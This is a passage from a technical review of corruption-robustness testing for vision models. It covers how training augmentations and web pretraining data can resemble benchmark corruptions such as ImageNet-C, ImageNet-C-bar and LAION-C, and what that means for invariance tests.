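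A network could learn remedies even more specialised than these. The near-chance scores in both directions fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the experiment measured the networks' accuracy and not what they computed internally.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that training on Gaussian noise made networks more robust to corruptions concentrated in an image's high spatial frequencies but less robust to those concentrated in the low ones, including fog and reduced contrast. High frequencies are fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel, and low frequencies are slow changes of brightness across the picture. Photographs are strongest at low frequencies, so pixel noise drowns out the fine detail first, and a network trained on noise learns to rely less on that detail. A detector that passes a noise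 test after noise training could therefore have become worse in fog.

This explains why noise training can do harm elsewhere, but not why training on one noise failed to help with the other in the 2018 experiment. Both noises alter each pixel independently of its neighbours, so both are spread across the frequencies in much the same way. The failure must come from a difference between them that is more specific than frequency.

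In *Why Do Deep Convolutional Networks Generalize So Poorly to Small Image Transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2019) showed that shifting or rescaling an image very slightly can drastically change a network's prediction. Developers commonly train on shifted and rescaled images to prevent this, but Azulay and Weiss concluded that such training makes networks invariant to these transformations only for images very similar to typical training images.

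If the same holds for fog, a detector could be unaffected by simulated fog on familiar-looking streets and still fail when the same program adds fog to an unusual scene. Testing on unusual images could then reveal a weakness that testing on new but ordinary photographs would not, though it would still test only simulated fog.

These explanations are compatible. A network could learn the statistics of one type of noise, rely too heavily on certain frequencies, and do both only for familiar kinds of images.

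### Retraining on the images that failed

Software testers often run invariance tests in a loop. They transform images, add those on which the model violates the relation to the training data, retrain the model and test it again. This is a sensible way to repair a model, but the second test uses transformations the model has just been trained on, so it meets the first condition for a circular test. To find out whether the repair extends beyond those transformations, the testers have to measure something outside the loop.

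Five studies that retrained models on transformed images differ in how far they did so:

| Study | Retrained on | Tested on other transformations? | Unaltered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepTest* | simulated rain and fog | no | originals of the altered driving images |
| *Testing Deep Learning Models* | rotated, shifted, sheared or zoomed digits | no | ordinary digits |
| *Enhancing Deep Learning Model Robustness through Metamorphic Re-Training* | transformations from a fixed pool | no | ordinary small photographs |
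| Wang and Su | street images with an added object | no | 100 driving images from a separate set |
| Mzoughi and colleagues | SegRMT or gradient-based images | yes | ordinary street scenes |

None of them tested the retrained models separately on real fog, rain or glare.

*DeepTest* added simulated rain and fog to images from one recorded drive. It retrained a steering network on its original training data and a random 66% of the altered images, then tested the network on the other 34% and on the unaltered versions of those images. *DeepTest* reports that retraining can improve accuracy by up to 46%, but the mean squared error on the unaltered images fell only from 0.10 to 0.09, so the larger gains must have been on the images with simulated weather.

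The random split makes those gains hard to interpret. Neighbouring frames from one drive can be almost identical, so some test images may have been near-copies of training images, with the same effects added. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* also reports the objection that such filters cannot simulate complex weather. If so, learning to steer on filtered images may help little in real heavy rain.

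The experiments in *Testing Deep Learning Models* show how much practice can change a test result. They used handwritten digits from MNIST, on which a classifier with no augmentation scored 99.26%. Some of the accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Change to the digits | Ordinary training, altered test | Altered training, altered test | Altered training, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 30° | 96.23 | 99.20 | 99.03 |
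| Rotation, 60° | 74.99 | 98.80 | 99.06 |
| Rotation, 90° | 57.04 | 98.45 | 98.72 |
| Zoom, 0.5 to 1.5 | 90.24 | 98.81 | 99.26 |
| Zoom, 2.5 to 3.5 | 23.56 | 97.18 | 17.21 |

Training on 90° rotations raised accuracy on such rotations from 57% to 98% and barely reduced it on ordinary digits. Training on the strongest zoom worked just as well on zoomed digits, but the resulting classifier recognised only 17% of ordinary ones. The milder zoom range includes a factor of 1, which leaves a digit unchanged, but the stronger range doesn't, so this classifier was trained only on strongly zoomed digits and apparently learned to recognise only those.

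An invariance test would have exposed this, even though the classifier had trained on the transformation. Its error rates are about 83% on ordinary digits and 3% on zoomed ones, so its predictions for the two versions must differ on at least 80% of the digits. The rotation-trained classifiers would do far better on the same kind of test. The one trained on 90° rotations has error rates of 1.28% and 1.55%, so its predictions would differ on at most 2.8% of the digits. Its wider robustness is unknown, because there are no results for it on zoomed digits, or for any of the others on a change they had not been trained on.

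*Enhancing Deep Learning Model Robustness through Metamorphic Re-Training*, a student report from a course at the Technical University of Munich, describes a program that tests a model on a pool of metamorphic relations, retrains it on those it failed, and then tests it on the same pool again. The students call the share of passed tests "robustness". On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the average pass rate was 84.75% with this method and 75.75% with ordinary versions of the same training algorithms.

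However, accuracy was lower with the loop. The correct class was among the model's top five guesses 63.25% of the time with the loop and 67.5% without it. With ten classes, random guessing would achieve 50%. The students used only 0.1% of the collection, which would be about 60 photographs, and only a fifth of these for testing, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

Their results on CIFAR-100 show more plainly why a pass rate is not enough. With plenty of labelled data, every version of the training reached a pass rate of 100%, with or without the loop, but the average top-five accuracy was only about 25%. In an earlier run with very little data, one model without the loop passed every test with a top-five accuracy of 6%, barely above the 5% expected from guessing among 100 classes. The students call the results with plentiful data "perfect robustification", but they don't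 show that the models could handle transformations outside the pool.

Wang and Su used a better measure for their object detector, its accuracy on 100 real driving images that were used neither to create the altered images nor to train the detector. After training the detector on 900 labelled street images, they inserted extra objects into these images and collected 18,707 altered versions that made it fail. They then continued the training in three separate ways. The average score on the 100 driving images was 9.3 with the original images alone, 10.5 with the originals plus 900 of the failures, and 8.6 with the originals plus 900 altered images chosen without checking whether the detector failed on them.

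Since those 100 images were unaltered, the detector couldn't have raised its score just by learning to ignore inserted objects. The gain from adding the failures is therefore some evidence of a wider benefit. But the gain is small and comes from few images, and the detector remained very inaccurate, scoring 10.5 out of 100. The drop to 8.6 shows that adding transformed images doesn't always help.

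The drop may have occurred because the altered images kept the original labels, so the inserted objects had no boxes and counted as background during training. Wang and Su suggest overfitting instead. They left retesting the retrained detector to future work, so there is no violation rate after retraining to compare with its accuracy on real images.

Some methods choose test images because they are useful for retraining. *RobOT* (2021) scores each test case by how much it is likely to improve the model's robustness, and uses this score to generate more cases. These cases may be excellent for training, but once the model has trained on them, the team needs different ones to check the result.

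Zhu, Tran and colleagues (2023) included such a check in a method they tried on the perception system of an autonomous racing car. They identified scenarios in which the system performed poorly, then retrained it on data for those scenarios, mixed with a random sample of the original training data so that it would retain what it had already learned. They tested it on both those scenarios and others, to see whether the retraining had worked and whether it had worsened performance elsewhere. The same procedure could test for wider robustness if the other scenarios included conditions absent from both rounds of training.

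## Transformations that resemble those in training

Researchers who want to avoid a circular test usually exclude the test's corruptions from the training augmentations. But different algorithms can produce very similar images, so training on one may still improve a model's performance on the other.

### Excluding corruptions by name

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) followed this rule carefully in *AugMix*. Their method makes three copies of a training image and alters each with a chain of one to three simple operations, such as rotating, shifting or solarising (inverting the brightest pixels). It blends the copies with random weights, then blends the result with the original. The researchers took the operations from an earlier method, AutoAugment, but removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out a square) because these overlap with ImageNet-C. They also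 used no noise or blur. One rival method they tested adds Gaussian noise to patches of an image, and they substituted uniform noise because ImageNet-C includes Gaussian noise.

A small experiment by Mintun and colleagues shows why this may not be enough. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with a single basic type of transformation, and blended altered copies of each image as AugMix does. They tested the networks on motion-blurred images, which none had trained on. The networks trained on geometric changes did much better than a network trained on clean images, while those trained on colour changes did no better.

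The likely reason is that blending shifted copies of an image blurs it. For example, a row of six pixels that runs from dark to light might have brightness 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Shifting it right by one pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, and shifting it by two gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The average of the three rows is 0, 0, 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, which is what a three-pixel motion blur would produce. AugMix draws its shifts and weights at random, so its output seldom matches a blur exactly, but it can come close.

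Noise can get into training in the same way. *PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) is an augmentation method that blends random filters, distortions of shape and changes of colour. It leaves out added noise because most benchmarks forbid it in training. The colour changes alone still raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes from 27.3% to 67.4% on the three ImageNet-C noises, while its accuracy on the weather corruptions stayed at about 54%. The researchers found that blending a recoloured image with the original can produce something very like noise. Blending a filtered image with the original can produce something like fog or frost, so a team that removes the fog program from its training may still be training on images that resemble its output.

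A list of exclusions also protects only the benchmark it was written for. Hendrycks and colleagues report that AugMix lowered the average flip rate on ImageNet-P, relative to AlexNet, from 57.2% to 37.4%. But AugMix shifts images sideways during training, which is also one of the ImageNet-P perturbations. It also trains the network directly for invariance by penalising differences between its outputs on an image and on two altered copies. At least part of the improvement on ImageNet-P may therefore come from training for what the benchmark measures.

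### A distance between transformations

To study resemblance, Mintun and colleagues needed a number for how alike two transformations are. Comparing pixels wouldn't work well, since two samples of the same noise differ at almost every pixel. They compared what the transformations do to a network's features instead. Features are the numbers in the last layer before the network chooses a class, written here as h(x) for an image x. The code for a transformation t is the average change it causes:

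g(t) = average over images x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

The distance between two transformations is the Euclidean distance between their codes. The network that supplies the features is trained with default augmentation only, because training it on the transformations might make its features change very little when they are applied.

Augmentation methods and corruptions such as motion blur each produce a distribution of transformations. The simplest way to compare two distributions is to measure the distance between their average codes, but this distance predicted error poorly. The researchers trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur in varying proportions, then tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero.

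Invented numbers on a single axis show the problem. Suppose that impulse noise has code 0 and motion blur has code 10. A mixture with 5% noise has an average of 9.5, which is almost as far from the noise as pure blur is. But the mixture still contains samples at 0, and a network that sees a few of those may learn all it needs to. Mintun and colleagues attribute this to networks' ability to memorise rare examples. They therefore measure how close the augmentation ever comes to the corruption:

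D(A, C) = min over a in A of ‖g(a) − average over c in C of g(c)‖

Here A is a finite sample of augmentations and C is a sample of one corruption. D, the "minimal sample distance", is small if even one sampled augmentation is close to the average of C, however rare such augmentations are. A corruption used in a test may therefore not be new to a model, even if only a tiny part of the model's training resembled it.

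### A test with 512 augmentation schemes

If resemblance matters, augmentation schemes with a smaller distance to a corruption should produce networks with lower error on it. Mintun and colleagues took nine basic operations, five geometric and four affecting colour, none of which is an ImageNet-C corruption. They made a scheme from every subset of the nine, for a total of 2⁹ = 512. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each scheme and measured its error on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to CIFAR-10 images. To calculate the distances, they sampled 100,000 augmentations from each scheme.

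For each corruption, they then compared the order of the 512 schemes by distance with their order by error. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, reaching 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. The other three were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). The general pattern held with features from a different network, VGG-19, but some individual results changed. The correlation exceeded 0.6 for only ten corruptions, and the other five included fog (0.60), snow (0.53) and brightness (0.08).

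For particular pairs of augmentation and corruption, the distances were what one would expect from looking at the images. Solarising and impulse noise both put bright pixels into an image, and including solarising in an augmentation scheme brought it much closer to impulse noise but hardly changed its distance to motion blur. Including sideways shifts brought a scheme much closer to motion blur, with little change in its distance to impulse noise.

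The researchers suggest that the measure may fail for brightness because brightness is a single property that varies widely between ordinary images, so the features may not represent it well. Among the published augmentation methods they tried, AutoAugment's distance to fog also did not predict its error on fog, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use the measure to check a fog test.

A correlation across schemes doesn't prove that resemblance causes the improvement. A scheme with more operations produces more varied images, so it will usually come closer to any given corruption, and the variety itself might cause the improvement. Mintun and colleagues partly addressed this in a further experiment. They drew 100,000 transformations from AugMix, sorted them by their distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on subsets of them. About 1,000 randomly chosen transformations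 worked as well as the roughly five million that normal AugMix training would produce. Using the 100 closest raised accuracy about one percentage point above full AugMix, while using the most distant ones lowered accuracy by about five points. All of these transformations came from the same method, so the gap is hard to explain without resemblance, although the distant ones may also have been less varied.

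The small gain from using only the closest transformations fits the mixing experiment, in which occasional training on similar transformations brought most of the benefit and constant training added little.

### Corruptions chosen to be unlike ImageNet-C

If augmentation helps on ImageNet-C partly because the training images resemble its corruptions, it should help less on corruptions that the training images don't resemble. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar (ImageNet-C̄). They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, each at ten strengths that left the images recognisable to people.

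Choosing corruptions by distance alone would have favoured extreme ones, since stronger distortion usually means greater distance. The researchers therefore assembled 100,000 candidate sets of ten corruptions, each with an average error within 1% of ImageNet-C's for a network trained with default augmentation. For every corruption in a set, they measured the distance to the closest ImageNet-C corruption. They used the distance between averages because they were comparing single corruptions. The ten corruptions that contributed most to a set's distance became the benchmark. These include checkerboards, sparkles, wave patterns and several kinds of cloud-like noise.

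The researchers settled this procedure before they looked at the results for different augmentation methods, so they could not have chosen corruptions to make a particular method look bad. They also checked whether the new set was simply harder for any good network. For five networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness, error changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 percentage points from the old set to the new one, whereas every augmentation method tested had a higher error on the new set.

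### How much of each gain survives

The baseline network, a ResNet-50 with default augmentation, has an error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new set. Another network's gain on each set is the baseline's error minus that network's error, in percentage points. Dividing the gain on the new set by the gain on ImageNet-C gives the share of the gain that remains. The last column shows the gain on the new set without blue noise, a corruption that needs separate treatment.

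| Method | What it adds to training | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new set | Share surviving | Gain without blue noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | operations chosen to reduce error on clean images | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% | 0.6 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | photographs redrawn in other visual styles | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% | 0.6 |
| AugMix | blends of simply altered copies | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% | 3.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | Gaussian noise in a square patch | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% | 0.3 |
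| ANT | noise that a program learns to make harmful | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% | 0.6 |
| DeepAugment | outputs of image-processing networks with disturbed weights | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% | 4.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | both | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% | 6.7 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix have nearly the same error on ImageNet-C, 49.3% and 49.2%, but AugMix is about four points better on the new set. AugMix also kept more of its gain on CIFAR-10, 70% compared with 33% for Patch Gaussian.

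The last three rows are less reliable than the others. For ANT and the two versions of DeepAugment, Mintun and colleagues used only one network each, while the other figures are averages over five training runs. The methods' developers had trained these networks with different settings, which may explain some of the gain over the baseline. The Stylized-ImageNet networks also started from a pretrained network.

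Even a check that only compared the names of training transformations and test corruptions would have flagged Patch Gaussian. According to *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019), the method approaches ordinary Gaussian noise as the patch grows, and Gaussian noise is an ImageNet-C corruption. AutoAugment and ImageNet-C both include a contrast change. AugMix therefore better shows what resemblance alone can do. Its developers had removed every operation that overlapped with the test, and it still lost two-fifths of its gain when the corruptions changed.

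These are error rates against true labels, but they also set a minimum for the violation rate in an invariance test. With a clean error of about 24%, that minimum is about 34% for the baseline on either set. For a network trained with Patch Gaussian, it would be about 25% on ImageNet-C and 33% on the new corruptions.

The baseline had an error of 68.6% on blue noise, and every method reduced this substantially, ANT to 35.8%. Mintun and colleagues note that blue noise is conceptually similar to impulse noise, and that their measure may have overestimated its distance from ImageNet-C. Without blue noise, Patch Gaussian, ANT, AutoAugment and Stylized-ImageNet are all within 0.7 points of the baseline, and most of ANT's remaining gain disappears. Leaving out a corruption after seeing the results is risky, since one can make a method look bad that way. The similarity to impulse noise is a reason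 to exclude blue noise that doesn't depend on the scores, but the last column still deserves less trust than the others.

AugMix and DeepAugment keep a clear advantage even without blue noise, but its size varies by corruption. Together they reduced the error on single-frequency noise by 31 points, but on inverse sparkles by only about two. Mintun and colleagues conclude that methods producing a wide range of images carry over better, probably because some of those images will resemble almost any new corruption. This is encouraging for developers who want robust models, but it makes testing harder, because more varied training makes it more difficult to find a corruption that is truly new to the model.

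Stylized-ImageNet doesn't fit this explanation well. Its images look quite unlike any ImageNet-C corruption, yet its gain fell by two-thirds on the new set. Mintun and colleagues suggest that redrawing photographs mainly changes their texture, which would help most with corruptions of fine detail, and the new set has fewer of those. If they are right, training can favour a particular benchmark even when the training images don't look like the benchmark's corruptions.

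### Evidence from other groups

Modas and colleagues measured resemblance between individual images instead of average effects, using features from a network called SimCLRv2. They took 1,000 photographs, each with 75 corrupted versions, and measured the distance from each corrupted version to the closest of 100 augmented copies of the same photograph. The average distance was 0.0254 with no augmentation, 0.0175 with AugMix and 0.0077 with their own method, PRIME. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose as the distance fell, from 39.2% to 48.3% to 55.0%. Three methods are too few to establish a correlation, but the result agrees with that of Mintun and colleagues.

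They also tested networks on ImageNet-C-bar, so we can compute surviving shares from their results:

| Method | ResNet-50, all of ImageNet | ResNet-18, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 71% | 54% |
| DeepAugment | 62% | 48% |
| PRIME | 61% | 45% |

Modas and colleagues say that PRIME's gains carry over to other corrupted data sets. Somewhat more than half the gain carries over on the full ImageNet, and somewhat less than half on the smaller collection. The result on the smaller collection is harder to interpret, because the standard network's error there was already lower on the new set (44.9%) than on ImageNet-C (50.3%), which left less room for improvement.

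Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) propose a measure that needs no feature space in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*. They train one network on corruption 1, another on corruption 2 and a third, s, on neither. Let R(m, c) be network m's accuracy on images with corruption c, divided by its accuracy on clean images. The overlap is

O = ½ { [R(1, c₂) − R(s, c₂)] / [R(2, c₂) − R(s, c₂)] + [R(2, c₁) − R(s, c₁)] / [R(1, c₁) − R(s, c₁)] }

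or zero if this is negative. Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the tested one. Suppose the ordinary network keeps 50% of its accuracy under either corruption, and training on a corruption raises this to 90%. If training on the first raises the figure for the second to 60%, and training on the second raises the figure for the first to 58%, the overlap is ½ (10/40 + 8/40), or about 0.23.

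This measures whether training on one corruption helps with another, which is what a tester cares about. However, it takes a lot of training. Computing the overlaps for all pairs of ImageNet-C corruptions, with two network designs, required thirty trained networks and two weeks on one graphics processor.

The three ImageNet-C noises overlap strongly, and so do the corruptions that damage texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression). The benchmark's 15 corruptions therefore provide less evidence than 15 unrelated ones would. Laugros and colleagues compared the eight corruptions that overlap most with the other seven, using errors relative to AlexNet. ANT improved on a standard ResNet-50 by 21 points on the first group but by only 5 on the second. DeepAugment improved on it by 22 and 10 points.

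Geirhos and colleagues' networks failed to generalize from one pixel noise to the other, which seems to conflict with the overlap between noises, though the low contrast of the uniform-noise images may explain part of the failure. In any case, a tester can't judge by eye alone whether two transformations are close.

Laugros and colleagues also found two corruptions that overlap with none of the 15. One paints over the edges of the image with a single shade of grey, and the other covers a square inside it. The errors, again relative to AlexNet, were:

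| Network | Painted edges | Covered square |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 53 | 63 |
| AugMix | 50 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 56 | 69 |
| ANT | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 60 | 72 |

Stylized-ImageNet, ANT and DeepAugment all do better than the standard network on ImageNet-C but worse here, so a method can improve robustness to one set of corruptions and reduce it for another. AugMix did not get worse, possibly because rotating and shifting images in training leaves blank strips along their edges, which somewhat resemble painted edges. Mintun and colleagues offer a similar explanation for AutoAugment's good result on checkerboards, which hide parts of the image.

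### Use of these findings since 2021

Researchers still test on corruptions that closely resemble those used in training. *BIRD* (2025), which transfers robustness from one network to another, trains the first network on ImageNet-C's main corruptions and tests the second on its four extra validation corruptions to measure what it calls generalised robustness. But Mintun and colleagues had warned that these four resemble the main ones and would not work well as a check on generalisation. A good result on them shows that robustness carries over to similar corruptions, which is useful to know but a weaker claim than generalised robustness.

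Other papers have adopted the newer benchmark. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports results on both the original and the C-bar corruptions for three datasets of small images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) tests on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC, a set of 12 corruptions that account for a scene's three-dimensional layout. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) uses the overlapping score to assemble new benchmarks.

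ImageNet-C-bar, like ImageNet-C, can become less independent with repeated use. The method for choosing the set may therefore stay useful longer than the set itself, since a team can use it to find corruptions far from its own augmentations. The team will have to decide how far is far enough, because Mintun and colleagues give no distance beyond which a test counts as independent. They also did not study real conditions, although they suggest that resemblance between training and test transformations could explain why other researchers disagree about whether gains on artificial corruptions carry over to real conditions.

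## Pretraining data that already contain the test corruptions

Developers who want an independent test can leave its transformations out of their augmentations, but many perception models start from a network that someone else has already trained on pictures from the web. CLIP, a widely used family of these networks, learns to match pictures with their captions. Its open versions train on collections such as LAION-400M, which holds about 400 million pairs. Some of the pictures are blurred, grainy or heavily compressed, so the network has already trained on these corruptions, although nobody planned it and no list of augmentations will include them.

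Pretraining data that happen to contain the test corruptions can make an invariance test circular, just as augmentation can. This exposure is harder to rule out, because the data may include hundreds of millions of images that nobody has looked through.

### Six distortions that should be rare on the web

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, built a benchmark for models trained on web images. They wanted distortions too odd to occur often even in a very large collection, and chose six:

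- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with part of another photograph of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and moves its colour channels apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture in short line segments.
- Geometric shapes scatters 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and similar figures over it.
- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
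- Luminance checkerboard changes the brightness of the squares in a 14 by 14 grid.

Each distortion has five strengths. The researchers applied every distortion at every strength to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs in 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, which gave 131,040 images. They tested 58 models, but only 16 appear in every analysis.

The distortions may not be new to the models. Photo mosaics and collages exist online, and the glitch effect is based on publicly available software that other people may have used to make pictures for the web.

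### Why ImageNet-C is probably closer to web images

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that ImageNet-C resembles web data more than their own benchmark does. They searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures similar to ImageNet-C's. This shows that LAION contains such pictures, but not how common they are.

The LAION-C paper also reports that average accuracy stayed close to 60% or above on ImageNet-C but fell much more steeply on LAION-C as the distortions grew stronger. It argues that a model can do very well on a test only if it generalises well or the test resembles its training data. But the strongest level of each new distortion was set so that either people or a standard vision model would do no better than chance. LAION-C was therefore bound to be hard, whether or not its distortions are rare on the web.

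The scores show that ImageNet-C has become less useful for telling good models apart. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two benchmarks was 0.66. Ignoring ties, the benchmarks rank about one in six pairs of models in opposite orders.

The third comparison uses the Fréchet inception distance. It summarises each collection of images by the average μ and the covariance Σ of its features:

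FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

With features from a CLIP network, the distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

This is the most direct evidence of the three, but a distance between whole collections can miss rare examples. Suppose that, on a single feature, ordinary web pictures average 0 and blurred ones average 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. If a web collection contains no blurred pictures, its distance from a test set of blurred pictures is 100. If one web picture in a thousand is blurred, the distance only falls to 99.8, even though a collection of 400 million would then contain 400,000 blurred pictures. Mintun and colleagues' mixing experiment suggests that a network can learn a corruption from a very small share of its training images, so even a distance of 70 doesn't guarantee that a distortion is new to the network.

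Researchers still use ImageNet-C widely. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of methods that adjust a model while it is in use, lists it as a standard benchmark. *Suppress and Diversify* applies the same 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C to newer photographs. Whether the web contains such corruptions matters much less for networks trained only on ImageNet.

### Removing one kind of picture from web data

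Measuring how much of a model's accuracy comes from training on such pictures would require removing them from the training data and retraining the model. Li and colleagues did not do this for corruptions, but two earlier studies did it for drawings and paintings.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, started with about 200 million LAION pictures. One of their test sets was ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of sketches of ImageNet's classes. For each sketch, they removed every LAION picture more similar to it than the closest ImageNet training picture. This removed about 8.3 million pictures, but the retrained CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. They would have expected an ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy as CLIP on ordinary photographs to reach only about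 14%. They concluded that close similarity between training and test pictures can't explain most of CLIP's success.

However, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that removing close matches to all the test sets still left at least 11 million other sketches and paintings in the training data. They therefore set out to remove all such images. They labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. Strict thresholds left 57 million natural images. They then trained one CLIP network on these and another on a random 57 million LAION pictures.

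On test sets cleaned in the same way, average accuracy on renditions was 17.8% for the network trained on natural images and 39.6% for the other. The first network therefore reached about 45% of the other's accuracy on renditions, although it had no renditions in its training data. On natural images, it was slightly better, with 39.7% against 37.0%. When the researchers replaced 13 million of the natural images with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8%. They also repeated the main comparison with smaller training sets, down to 4 million images, and the ratio between the two networks' accuracies stayed around 0.4 for most rendition test sets.

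The researchers conclude that web-scale training creates only an "illusion" of generalisation to unseen domains. If they mean that no generalisation occurs, the claim is too strong, because 17.8% accuracy is far above chance. But training on images from those domains clearly accounts for more than half of the accuracy.

We can't assume this fraction holds for blur or noise. The labelling rules counted blurry and grainy photographs as natural if their texture was still visible, so both networks could learn from them. A similar experiment for blur would also need a clear boundary between blurred and sharp pictures, but blur varies continuously.

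### Fine-tuning on LAION-C

Li and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, adding the test's distortions to the training. They wanted to check that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify. They took a large vision transformer, pretrained on two billion web pictures and then on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with LAION-C's distortions. Its accuracy, in per cent, was:

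| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Unaltered | 99.8 | 99.2 |

The test photographs were not used in training, so the model had learned the distortions rather than the individual pictures. An invariance test would show the same change. If the model's accuracy on unaltered images also holds for the photographs in LAION-C, redrawing them in vertical lines changed at least 48.6% of its predictions before fine-tuning and at most 7.2% afterwards. A team that allowed up to 10% of predictions to change would have rejected the model before fine-tuning and approved it afterwards.

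The figures for stickers and geometric shapes need some caution because a separate breakdown by strength gives averages before fine-tuning of about 45% for stickers and 12% for shapes, instead of 24.6% and 64.4%. The breakdown for mosaic matches the table to within two percentage points, so the large gain there is more reliable.

Li and colleagues warn against fine-tuning on LAION-C as a route to general robustness. They think the fine-tuned model probably succeeded by using features that people would not use, and they ask others to train on the benchmark only for analysis. They report the model's results only on unaltered images and the six distortions it was trained on. The 2018 networks trained on a single distortion are a reason to doubt that its gains would extend much further.

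### Does it matter if the model has seen real blur?

A network that has learned from many real blurred photographs may simply be good at recognising things in blurred photographs, which is what its users want. It may therefore seem odd to count this kind of practice against the model.

The objection is largely right about blur. Training on real blur differs from training on simulated fog because the blurred photographs record the actual condition. A model that wasn't trained on output from the test's blur program can't have learned that program's peculiarities, so passing the test is some evidence that it copes with real blur. This evidence is weaker if the training pictures also include blur made by photo-editing software, which may closely resemble the test's.

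Passing a corruption test is much weaker evidence that a model can handle new conditions when its pretraining data already contain the test corruptions. If a network trained on clean photographs handles 15 unfamiliar corruptions, one can reasonably hope that it will handle a sixteenth. But a network that handles only familiar conditions will also pass if its training data included those 15. A good score on blur may therefore support using a detector on a vibrating camera, but it is little evidence that the detector can handle an unusual lens fault absent from the training data.

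Training on blurred images doesn't guarantee robustness to blur either. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 84 CLIP models by Tu and colleagues, in which the design of the image network strongly affected sensitivity to blur. Web pictures may also differ from what a car's camera records, because people tend to post photographs that came out well. A caption such as "a night out in the fog" doesn't teach a model where the pedestrians are.

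Noise seems to remain difficult too. *SwordBench* (2026) tested ImageNet-C's corruptions on pictures of two concepts, and only Gaussian and shot noise lowered accuracy consistently across different networks. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, are fairly robust to many common corruptions, "presumably" because their training data contain so many examples. The paper does not measure this. Its own tests use corruptions that affect these models more, including Gaussian noise, motion blur and snow. All three are in ImageNet-C, so training on web pictures has evidently not made the whole benchmark easy.

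### Vision-language models for driving

A vision-language model may give steady answers on corrupted images for reasons unrelated to how well it sees. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on driving questions whose images had artificial glare, fog, motion blur or lens occlusion added. On DrivingVQA, which uses questions from French driving theory tests, no model lost more than 2.2 percentage points under any of the four corruptions.

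The same models did worse on NuScenes-QA-mini, where the questions are more about particular objects, their number and their positions. Glare cut Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5%, while fog reduced it only to 40.6%. On DrivingVQA, the same model's accuracy rose slightly under glare, from 55.8% to 56.4%.

Mammen and colleagues did not measure what the models had seen in pretraining. But each model had the same pretraining in both tests, so earlier exposure to glare can't by itself explain why glare mattered in one test and not the other. A more likely reason is that models can answer many of the theory questions from general driving knowledge, and each question has only two to four options. A model that relies little on the picture will give steady answers however badly the picture is degraded. Running the same questions with a blank picture would show how much the answers depend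 on the image.

DriveFusionQA-4B, a model tuned for driving questions, became slightly more accurate on NuScenes-QA-mini under all four corruptions, but its uncertainty became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The score for this fell from 61.6 to between 54.9 and 59.7, where 50 is chance. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar pattern across 13 models and 19 corruptions. Mild corruption could raise accuracy while making the models' probabilities less reliable, and a model could keep its answer while giving it less support. An invariance test that compares only the final answers would not detect these changes.

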